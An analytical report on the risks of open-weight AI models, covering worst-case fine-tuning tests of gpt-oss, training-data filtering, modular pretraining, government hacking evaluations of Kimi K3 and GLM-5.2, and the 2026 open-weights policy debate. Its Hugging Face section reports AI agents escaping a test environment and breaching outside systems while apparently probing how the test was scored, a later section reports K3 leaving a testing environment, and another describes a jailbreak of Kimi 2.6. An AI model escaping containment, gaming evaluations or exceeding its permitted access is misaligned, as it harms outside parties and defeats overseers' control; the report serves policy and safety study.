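"High" is a level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rules for dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful extra help, or uplift, in creating known biological threats. On the first question, which concerns absolute risk, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the retrained model did not reach High in either field. On the second, which concerns marginal risk, OpenAI found that another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss on most biology tests.

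Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss, and that OpenAI also considers how an attack might happen and which safeguards are available.

### Results in biology

Wallace and colleagues used four biology tests. OpenAI had created one, built two with the outside group Gryphon Scientific, and adapted the fourth from other researchers' work. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, helped run four more. The researchers compared the retrained gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. They also compared it with three open-weight models from China: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

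| Test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against the open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down (multiple choice) | one point better | about level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | worse | slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers about biological threats | worse | no clear difference |
| Diagnosing failed experiments from unpublished procedures | worse | clearly better than all three |
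| SecureBio's four tests, on average | about level | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

Experts with doctorates wrote the unpublished procedures from their own laboratory work, so no model could have found the answers online. The retrained gpt-oss beat the approximate expert score on the long written answers but scored below experts at finding errors in procedures. Novices in the laboratory trial similarly couldn't tell when a model's advice was wrong.

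The comparison with the other open models probably makes gpt-oss look more dangerous than it was, because Wallace and colleagues did not retrain those models or give them the same tools. The comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds, because a model that equals o3 on the outside tests may not be far below the High threshold. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below High, but in July 2025 it had treated a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology.

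### Results in hacking

For hacking, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges from public competitions, in which a contestant exploits a deliberately flawed program to find hidden text. They trained gpt-oss on 264 of the easier and unclassified challenges and kept the professional ones for the final test. They also used five simulated computer networks, where an attacker has to explore the network and combine many steps.

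The retraining made little difference. The retrained model did slightly better than the original on the professional challenges, but the difference was within the margin of error, and it scored below o3. On the simulated networks, every model, including o3, failed every time unless the researchers gave it hints.

The original gpt-oss never refused in these tests, so refusals could not explain the poor results. Most of the failures came from wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools or giving up on promising approaches too soon, rather than from a lack of security knowledge. The model had already been trained extensively on long tasks, so training on a few hundred hacking challenges added little.

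Repeated attempts help more. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching published code for flaws on a private computer could make that many attempts, but that many on a company's live system would probably attract attention.

### Who judged the test, and against what

OpenAI ran most of the tests, defined the threshold and made the decision about its own product. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, object that the process depended on an internal framework and had no external oversight. They are right about the decision, but their objection is too strong about the testing. Outside groups had created or helped to create many of the tests, SecureBio helped to run some of them, and others gave feedback. Outsiders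 can't check the retrained versions because OpenAI did not release them. But anyone with enough money and skill can retrain the public weights and see whether they get a similar result, which is impossible with a closed model.

Özcan and colleagues also call the comparison with other models a moving target, because each open release raises the baseline for the next one. OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 had the same weakness. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk. OpenAI's first question is about absolute risk, which makes it the more important of the two. Rival companies may not ask either question. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar ability without comparable tests within weeks of the gpt-oss release.

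Another problem is that "worst case" means only the worst that OpenAI could produce in the summer of 2025. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short because their training sets were small, their software for guiding the model through a task was simple, and they did not try to teach the model the biology that OpenAI had filtered out. Several other methods they tested in hacking added no more than four percentage points, so an easy improvement seems unlikely. But an attacker can keep the weights for years and apply methods that nobody had thought of when OpenAI ran the test.

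### gpt-oss and the open models of late 2026

Published results comparing gpt-oss with the leading open models of late 2026 on the same biology and hacking tests are hard to find, but indirect evidence suggests that gpt-oss is now well behind. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by 6 to 12 months. If that still holds, the open models of late 2026 are about as capable as closed models from late 2025 or early 2026. Those closed models came well after o3, which already beat the retrained gpt-oss on most tests. Tom's Hardware also reported that Anthropic has claimed a popular Chinese model has hacking abilities in the same class as Anthropic's own Mythos models.

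Someone who wants a capable model without refusals therefore has little reason to choose gpt-oss, and its marginal risk today is probably very small. But OpenAI's favourable result doesn't cover the newer models, and few of their developers seem to have run such a test. When Casper and colleagues published their survey in March 2026, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported testing it before release by retraining it for harm.

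Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, has since called for stricter testing of open models in a risk framework it wrote with Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue that test results should trigger concern at a lower level of capability if the developer plans to publish the weights. They also expect the danger from the largest open models to come mainly from well-resourced attackers, the kind OpenAI had assumed, because these models are costly to run and retrain.

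### How the Deep Ignorance filter worked

OpenAI's tests measured what attackers could get out of a finished model. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce what attackers could get by removing material related to biological threats from the training text. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion word-pieces of text. One model learned from all the text, and others learned from filtered versions.

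The full filter has four steps:

1. A Llama model read 24,453 documents related to biological threats and produced a list of key terms, such as "pathogen".
2. A simple program searched every training document for those terms. If a document had fewer than two of them, it went straight into the training set. More than 90% of documents passed at this point.
3. A small AI classifier scored each remaining document on how likely it was to contain the unwanted material. It had learned from almost 200,000 examples, including some that experts had labelled.
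4. The program removed documents that scored above a set limit and returned the others to the training set.

The word search takes little computing power, and because of it the classifier had to read fewer than one document in ten. The classifier used 0.83% of the computing power needed to train the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 high-end chips.

None of the trained models used all four steps throughout. The "strong" version skipped the classifier and removed every document with at least two listed terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a shorter final part. The "weak" version did the same in the main part but used the classifier in the final part and removed 4.96% of documents there. Both versions therefore removed many harmless documents, including ones on ordinary biology.

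### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice set that researchers also used on the Llama models. They found that a model could score 46% by always picking the longest answer, so they dropped questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder test in which the model rated each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test.

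The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. That is encouraging, but all the models had modest abilities. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model got about half of the original WMDP biology questions right, and they did not turn any of the models into chatbots. A frontier model filtered the same way might lose abilities that these tests don't cover.

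O'Brien and colleagues found that the filtered models regained the knowledge slowly. They retrained the models on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps (a step is one small adjustment of the weights), using about 300 million word-pieces. The filtered models resisted this better than any model with a safeguard added after the main training. According to O'Brien and colleagues, earlier safeguards of that kind had consistently failed within a few hundred steps. Retraining on ordinary text did not bring the knowledge back in the filtered models, but it quickly undid one of the added safeguards.

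10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms. Each attempt took about 17 hours on two chips, and someone who can run 10,000 steps can probably run more. O'Brien and colleagues think finding good training material would be harder. The WMDP questions and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though they are only a harmless stand-in for dangerous information. Casper and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, think it is unclear how much of an obstacle finding such material would be.

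### Why the safeguard fails when the prompt contains the information

A filtered model lacks certain facts, but it can still use them when the prompt supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues took 1,000 summaries of biology papers and had an AI model write a question about each one. They asked the filtered models each question with and without its summary, and the models answered well when the prompt included the summary.

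This matters because many AI systems can search the web and add what they find to the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues argue that such a system may give users little uplift, since they could have found and read the same pages themselves. The argument is stronger for a single clear page than for scattered technical papers, which a model could combine and explain. But a model with no knowledge of virology may be as bad as a novice at finding and judging those papers. Casper and colleagues know of no tests of this in large models.

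A safeguard added after training made it harder for the filtered models to use information in the prompt. But no combination of defences in the study worked when the researchers both retrained the model and put that information in the prompt.

### Why filtering suits biology better than hacking

Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology consists of specific facts that appear in a small share of documents. A developer can remove those documents from the training data and still have a model that writes well, does mathematics and knows most of science. Hacking, however, relies largely on ordinary programming skill. A model has to understand how code works to find a flaw in it, and a programmer needs the same ability to fix the flaw. A filter that removed all the material useful for hacking would also remove what makes the model a good programmer.

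OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss support this account. The model failed at hacking mostly because it planned poorly and used tools poorly, and developers are trying to improve both skills for every kind of work. Even if a developer removed every text on computer security from the training data, the model might still become a better hacker as it got better at long programming tasks. Casper and colleagues list the overlap between attack and defence in computer security as an open question for filtering.

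Even in biology, filtering has to be thorough. For gpt-oss, OpenAI reused an earlier filter for dangerous material and roughly halved the text from several biology sources. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology text OpenAI had not reduced in this way. Halving the text probably achieved little because a model can learn a fact from the copies that remain. Casper and colleagues conclude that the results of filtering may depend on how a developer does it, but developers rarely publish enough detail for anyone to compare their methods.

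Filtering also works better on knowledge than on behavior. Other researchers had removed toxic and other harmful text from training data, but this did not consistently make their models harder to retrain for harm. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model needs precise information to explain a laboratory method, but not to be abusive or to try to carry out a harmful request. If they are right, filtering would not have prevented GPT-4chan, and it can't stop a cheerful model from encouraging someone to be violent.

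### Refusal training and safeguards meant to resist tampering

Refusal training leaves the model's knowledge in place, and the retrained gpt-oss refused almost no unsafe requests while keeping its general ability. Refusal training still affects people who use the model as released. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users have neither the skill nor the motive to remove safeguards from an open model, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers. However, users need less skill if they can download a version with the safeguards already removed, and hundreds of these appeared after the gpt-oss release, according to Özcan and colleagues.

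Other researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. Some train the model while simulating an attack on it, and others try to make it "unlearn" a subject. The inventors of these methods often report that the safeguards withstand thousands of training examples. When other researchers test them, the best withstand only a few hundred training steps, according to Casper and colleagues, and those that last longer usually damage the model's general knowledge or fluency. The defences that Hossain and colleagues tested on Llama mostly failed too.

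*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026) report that both filtering, which had seemed to be the exception, and safeguards designed to resist retraining can fail against tampering that takes few resources. Rosati and colleagues also suggest that filtering may add little or no resistance of its own. They tested the Deep Ignorance models with three runs per setting and at most 293 steps, so their evidence doesn't show what would happen over 10,000 steps, but it does make the 10,000-step result a poor guide to how much work a clever attacker would need.

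### Separable modules

Filtering gives a developer one model with fixed gaps in its knowledge. A company might want to sell a model with full knowledge of virology to vetted laboratories and publish another without it, but with filtering it would have to train two models. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) describe a way to get both from one training run. Most of them work at AE Studio, a technology company, and they collaborated with Anthropic.

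They added small groups of extra neurons, called modules, throughout the model, with one set for each sensitive subject. Training on general text updates the shared weights as usual. Training on virology text always updates the virology module, but updates the shared weights only part of the time. Most of the knowledge specific to virology therefore collects in the module, which the developer can delete after training.

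Roland and colleagues tested this on four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. They measured how well each model predicted text on a subject, compared with an ordinary model trained on everything:

compute ratio = training the ordinary model needed to predict the text equally well ÷ its full training

A ratio of 1 means the model does as well as the fully trained ordinary model, and a ratio of 0.6 means it does as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. Deleting a module lowered the ratio about as much as filtering the subject out, and general ability stayed close to normal. With four modules, one training run gives 16 possible models, because the developer can keep or delete each module separately.

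Neither method brings the ratio close to zero. In an early experiment with children's stories, the ratio for one removed topic was 0.61 with modules and 0.65 with filtering, because a model that knows English can predict much of a story on any topic. The ratio for removed subjects fell as the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. But Roland and colleagues write in a blog post that the larger models were still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms, which is what matters to an attacker.

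Modules did better than filtering when the researchers left half of the training text unlabelled. The average ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with modules and 0.85 with filtering, because a filter lets unlabelled virology into the training set. No developer can label trillions of word-pieces perfectly, so this tolerance for missing labels may be the method's most useful property for an open release. A developer that has good labels and wants only one restricted model would gain little from modules, because ordinary filtering also takes one training run.

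The method also resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, but the test was much easier than the one in Deep Ignorance. It assumed an attacker with about half a million tokens of text, roughly 600 times less than in that study. Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with much more text could recover part of the knowledge.

Deleting the cybersecurity module made the model worse at predicting security papers, but nobody tested whether it became worse at breaking into a computer. The module learned from research papers, while the shared weights learned from a large collection of ordinary code. The result therefore doesn't show that modules solve the problem of hacking. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* acknowledges that some abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

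In July 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned this research as a possible way to make open-weight models safer. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model and is not sure it ever will. Nobody yet knows whether the separation lasts through the training that turns a base model into a chatbot.

### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues list 16 open problems, several of which concern the limits of filtering. A model may be able to work out dangerous facts from harmless ones that a filter let through. Larger models learn more from each document, so they may need stricter filters. A filter built for English text may miss the same information in another language or in a picture. A developer may discover such a gap only after a long and expensive training run.

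Testing has no common standard either. Most studies of tampering cover only retraining, although people can change a model in many other ways. A safeguard that withstands one kind of change often fails against another, and testing every combination would be impractical. Without an agreed set of tests, a developer can pick those that its model passes, and the results for two models may not be comparable.

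Developers could also release a model in stages, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, but keep control for longer. A company could let people download most of a model while keeping some of its layers on its own servers. It could then watch for misuse and stop the service before deciding on a full release. This slows the model down, because the two parts have to exchange data constantly. Attackers may also be able to reconstruct the missing layers, though no one knows how hard that would be for a large model. A company could instead publish an encrypted model that works only with the company's help, but current methods can handle only tens of millions of parameters, less than a thousandth of the number in gpt-oss-120b.

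After a full release, a developer can still try to track its model. Researchers have hidden identifying marks in a model's weights and developed tests that show whether one model descends from another. Such tests could help trace the thousands of altered models on Hugging Face without relying on their labels, but they would not find copies kept on private computers.

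## Kimi K3: a near-frontier model that anyone can download

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, began offering its new model Kimi K3 through its own service, and on 27 July it published the weights. K3 scored close to the best American models on many public tests, whereas OpenAI's gpt-oss had been weaker than the company's best closed models when it came out. K3's release therefore came much closer to what people fear, which is a highly capable model that its developer can't take back. Most of the public testing since then has concerned hacking.

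### Who can run it

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 20 times as many as gpt-oss-120b. According to *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI's description accompanying the download, most of its layers consist of small sub-networks called experts, and each word-piece passes through only a few of them. K3 therefore uses only 104 billion parameters for each word-piece. This reduces computation but not memory use, because the next word-piece may pass through different experts, so the computer has to keep all of them in memory.

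Moonshot stores most of K3's weights in about four bits each, which makes the model roughly 1.4 terabytes. A top home graphics card holds about 32 gigabytes, less than a fortieth of that. The download page lists a Dell data-centre server with Nvidia's B300 chips as suitable hardware. Anyone with enough disk space can download K3, but running a private copy at a useful speed takes the budget of a company, a university or a well-funded criminal group. Other people would have to rent a server or pay a hosting company, which could look at their requests. They could also use Moonshot's own service, but *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that K3, unlike R1, did not come at a discount price.

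In Moonshot's own table, K3 narrowly beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects, with 77.8% against 76.8% and 77.6%. It trailed both on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, with 23.4% against 28.6% and 32.3%. Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* reports that K3 came fourth in the world on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests. In *Import AI 465*, Clark suspects that Moonshot tuned K3 to do well on popular tests and that this somewhat reduced its general ability. He works for Anthropic, a competitor, but the government results on hacking give his suspicion some support.

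Safeguards also affect such comparisons, because a test that leaves them on can understate what a closed model is able to do. One of Moonshot's coding tests has 80 tasks, including some on security. Fable 5 refused or handed over to a fallback model on 14 of the 80, and GPT-5.6 Sol's hacking filter blocked 10.

### The British and American assessment

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out. It covers only two tests because the way Moonshot was hosting the model limited which tests the institutes could run.

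The first test, ExploitBench, comes from Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs inside web pages. For each flaw, the model tries to build the most powerful attack it can, and the score reflects how far it gets. The most severe outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target.

The second test, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps, and the institutes estimate that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. K3 had ten attempts.

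The table shows the results alongside those of GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June. The average score of the leading American models comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws, out of 41, with the most severe outcome | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the network, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
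| Complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 0 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

K3 was the best open-weight model in these tests but a long way behind the best closed ones. Its average of 17 steps includes the one complete attack, so the other nine attempts ended at about step 15 on average. With only ten attempts, one success is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If the true rate is 10%, someone who makes ten attempts has about a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

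Those odds apply to the simulation, which is easier to attack than most real networks. It has no defenders or defensive software, and the model isn't penalised for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also ensured that a route through the network exists, and the model starts with access to the network. On a real network, nine failed attempts could easily alert somebody before the tenth. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. Many small organisations presumably have systems like that.

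K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this work. Nothing blocked the American models either, but only because the institutes tested them with their external filters switched off. The table therefore compares the models' capabilities rather than what the public can get from them. Filters will often stop people without special permission from getting a working attack out of a leading closed model, while anyone can get K3's weaker help. K3 may therefore be more useful to those people, even though it scored less than half as much.

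The Decoder suggests that K3's hacking may lag behind its strong general scores because Moonshot trained it on answers from Anthropic's Claude Fable. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of this practice, called distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain little about hacking. If this is what happened, a closed model's filters also limit what other models can learn from its answers. But the evidence is circumstantial, and a company that trained its model mostly on ordinary programming would get the same pattern without distillation.

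### How far open models trail closed ones

AISI measured the lag by matching leading open models with closed models that performed about as well and counting the months between their releases. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the simulated network it got as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore put the lag at 4 to 7 months in July 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

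The new range fits the best open model better than it fits open models in general. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older on the short tasks, but in the simulated network it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. DeepSeek's lag on that test must therefore be longer than seven months. However, AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adjust its testing software to suit them.

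CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) agrees with the estimate for that model and extends it beyond hacking. It puts GLM-5.2 level with Opus 4.6 at hacking, a lag of four months, and with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in overall ability, a lag of six. Both lags are at or below the low end of the 6 to 12 months that Casper and colleagues cite. Moonshot has caught up quickly. When CAISI tested an earlier Kimi model, K2 Thinking, in November 2025, the model trailed Anthropic's Opus 4 on hacking and software tasks, though Opus 4 was by then more than five months old.

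Open models are also cheaper to run, which matters to an attacker who needs many attempts. AISI estimates that a full-length attempt at the simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

AISI regards the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before similar abilities become available without safeguards. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had recorded. If the lag stayed at 4 to 7 months, open models would match them between August and November, but AISI warned that its results could not predict whether they would.

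Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August and reported that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with 24.4% for its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and 32.2% for K3, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview and 40.7% for GPT-5.5. The comparison is rough because Z.ai and CAISI may have run the test differently, but CAISI's figure for GLM-5.2 was only three points below Z.ai's. If Z.ai's result is right, open models trailed the frontier by about four months on this test, and K3 lost its lead among open models within weeks.

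Z.ai got this improvement entirely by training GLM-5.2 further. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company had the model practise finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments. K3's weakness at hacking is therefore poor evidence that open models will stay weak at it. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, about a quarter as many as K3, so more people can afford to run it. Z.ai planned to hold back the weights for about two weeks while selected security firms tested the model, which gives defenders far less time than the lag does.

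### What GLM-5.2 refuses

Refusals matter as well as ability, because a capable model that refused firmly would at least slow down people who lack the skill to change it. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that SaferAI, a safety non-profit, gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, and it refused none of them.

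CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 hacking requests that openly stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, even when the testers added publicly known tricks for getting round refusals. But it refused none of 10 ExploitBench tasks, which ask for technical hacking work without stating such a purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did and less often than other Chinese models.

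The two findings are compatible if SaferAI's tasks looked like ordinary technical work. They also suggest that GLM-5.2's refusals depend heavily on users admitting bad intentions, which an attacker need not do. Tech Against Terrorism found the same weakness in many models, open and closed. CAISI tested only the model as released. It calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, since anyone with the weights can remove the remaining refusals.

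### K3 after the release of its weights

AISI said in July that it would test K3 in the same way as GLM-5.2 once the weights were public, but none of the posts listed on its blog up to late October reports a result. In early August Frontier Security, a private American company, told Bloomberg that K3 had got out of an AISI testing environment, though without attacking anyone outside it. Yaron Singer, the company's chief executive, said the lack of safeguards made K3 "a very good hacking model", according to The Straits Times' *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say*.

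Singer's conclusion goes further than the episode supports. AISI publishes tests designed to check whether a model can break out of a closed environment, and an escape during one of those would be a test result rather than an accident. The press report doesn't make clear whether the escape happened in such a test. Neither AISI nor Moonshot had commented when the report was published.

Peter Garraghan, whose company Mindgard tests AI systems for weaknesses, told CBS News that every open-weight model has a stripped version. He was speaking generally, and Mindgard's published test was of an older model, Kimi 2.6. In September, after a week of work, Mindgard got past that model's original safeguards by manipulating its instructions, without changing the weights. The model then offered plans for attacks and weapons without further prompting, and wrote instructions for a second assistant with even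 fewer limits. CBS does not report that anyone checked whether the plans would work.

Misuse of a stripped K3 could take months to come to light, because a private server would send nothing back to Moonshot.

Moonshot changed its approach with a successor, K3.1 Pro, which it introduced on 24 October. The company said it had removed hacking-related data from the training text and from the practice tasks used in later training. It planned to publish the weights by 4 November. According to The Indian Express's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on the company's internal hacking test, against 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. Nobody outside the company has verified the figures.

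The model's score fell by only about a tenth, but its failures doubled, from 9.5% of the test to 19%. K3.1 Pro still did better than the original K3, so the filtering slowed the rise in hacking ability without reversing it. This is roughly what we would expect from the research on filtering, because much of the skill comes from ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Someone with the weights could also try to train the missing skill back in. In October AISI reported that filtering the training data of open biological models, which work with proteins instead of text, was effective, but that the effects did not necessarily last after such retraining.

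### The attack on Hugging Face

The most serious AI hacking incident of that July involved closed models. Over a mid-month weekend, AI agents broke into part of Hugging Face's internal systems and gained access to some internal datasets and several passwords and keys. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on the day K3 launched, says the company found no sign of tampering with the public models on its site. The company did not yet know whose model was responsible, and thought it could have been either a manipulated commercial model or an unrestricted open-weight one.

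OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype (OpenAI, 2026). It had been giving the models a hacking test, with their refusals reduced and its usual filters off, to measure their full ability. The models got out of the test environment, reached the internet and then entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI first said they were looking for the answers to the test. METR, a research group that examined their behaviour, concluded in August that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

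Keeping the weights closed did not prevent the attack, because OpenAI had loosened the safeguards itself, for a sensible reason, and its containment failed. No outsider had to steal the models or remove their safeguards. OpenAI has not shown that its normal filters would have stopped the attack. But it could identify the models, and it then deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it, which nobody could have done to every copy of a downloaded model.

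In July's government tests, K3 fell well short of the skill this attack needed. It could not fully exploit any of 41 known flaws, while OpenAI's models found and used previously unknown flaws in real systems. The incident is evidence of what the strongest closed models could do at the time, and open models may be able to do the same after the usual lag.

Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, in its defence after safeguards on Claude models blocked much of its investigation. SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* (2026) says that the same kind of safeguard was absent during the attack but hindered the clean-up.

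GLM-5.2 was useful partly because of the permissiveness that SaferAI criticised, but it was also good at the work. Three weeks before the incident, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, had found the model level with leading American models at investigating attacks and finding flaws. CAISI ranked it well below the best closed models, but mainly on building attacks and solving hacking puzzles, which require different skills from reading the records of an attack.

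Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. The companies that supported open weights in a public letter that July also argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'.

Developers of closed models can partly solve the problem by approving defenders in advance. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme for trusted security users. Approval can prevent refusals, but only for organisations that apply before an attack or get a quick reply during one. It doesn't solve the privacy problem, because an organisation would still have to send records containing stolen passwords to another company's computers.

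Hugging Face could use GLM-5.2 because it had the hardware and the staff to run a very large model at short notice. The small, weakly defended organisations that K3 might be able to attack mostly have neither. An attacker needs expensive hardware too, but can spread the cost over many targets.

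## The July 2026 letter and the rules on releasing weights

On 24 July 2026, three days before Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights, 25 companies and organisations released a letter urging the US government not to restrict open-weight models. K3 had nearly matched the best American models, and the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese developers, including sanctions. The first signatories, listed in NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, included Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Hugging Face and the French developer Mistral. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*. Anthropic did not sign. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 signatories by 2 August and credits Microsoft with organising the letter.

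### The letter and Amodei's reply

Most of the letter is about economics. The later version, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that open weights let startups, universities and public bodies build on an advanced model without training one themselves or paying frontier prices for every task. It also says that customers keep control of their data and don't depend on a single supplier.

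The signatories concede that developers can't control weights once they are released and that altered versions are hard to trace, but they still oppose a ban. They argue that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, and that outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can examine. They add that closed models can also be breached or fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories want the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing power and to avoid "premature restrictions". They also defend distillation, or training a model on another model's answers, as a common technique that differs from unlawful copying. They offer no measurements of how much attackers or defenders gain from open weights.

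Dario Amodei replied for Anthropic on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would not make anyone safer, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI, whether or not its weights are public. His second concern is misuse, where he thinks open-weight models may carry a higher risk than closed ones.

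Amodei asked for tighter controls on chips going to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory pre-release safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He welcomed proposals that would exempt less capable models, such as those from startups and universities.

He did not say what should happen to an open model that fails, and much of the dispute depends on the answer. A closed model can pass a test with the help of safeguards that anyone could remove from an open one. If the testers remove the safeguards first, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, a capable open model may fail where an equally capable closed one passes. A rule against releasing models that fail would then amount to a ban on the most capable open ones. If they test the model only as released, it can pass more easily, but the result is weak evidence of what it could do after other people modify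 it.

An article in Tech Policy Press takes a position between the two. It calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should have to reduce risks to acceptable levels, as developers of closed models should.

### Positions outside the AI companies

Scott Alexander, a blogger who has long written about the dangers of AI, explains why he is neutral in *Open Questions On Open Weights*, published on Astral Codex Ten. He expects open weights to be unsustainable in the long run but doesn't think a ban is worth fighting for now. He argues that governments refuse to prepare for a coming disaster and then react forcefully to the first small one. He therefore thinks people who worry about AI should save their political influence for dangers that would give no early warning, such as a superintelligent AI that hides its intentions until it is ready to act.

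By that standard, action against hacking can wait, because Alexander expects governments to step in after criminals with open models do billions of dollars of damage. He applies the same reasoning to bioterrorism. He expects AI to double the deadliness of an attack before multiplying it a thousandfold, and the first deaths to prompt a crackdown. He admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that there may be no small attack before a far deadlier one becomes possible. He also values open weights as the only way an AI can truly belong to its user.

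A further difficulty with his argument is that a ban imposed after the first attack can stop new releases but can't recall the model the attackers used. Waiting is therefore reasonable only if the models already public by then can't be used for a much worse attack.

Salvatore Sanfilippo, who created the Redis database and writes as antirez, believes AI may soon be very dangerous but considers open models the mildest of its risks. He expects the first serious accident to happen inside a leading laboratory while it tests a new model, as in the Hugging Face incident. He adds that a closed model is only a few terabytes, so one employee with the wrong goals could leak it. Open models come out after testing and after similarly capable models have been available through a service for some time. He would like an international organisation to judge whether models are safe, because he doesn't think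 any company should judge its own.

The claim about timing is broadly right, since open models have trailed closed ones by months. There is less support for the claim about testing, because few developers besides OpenAI seem to have tested what an attacker could turn their open models into.

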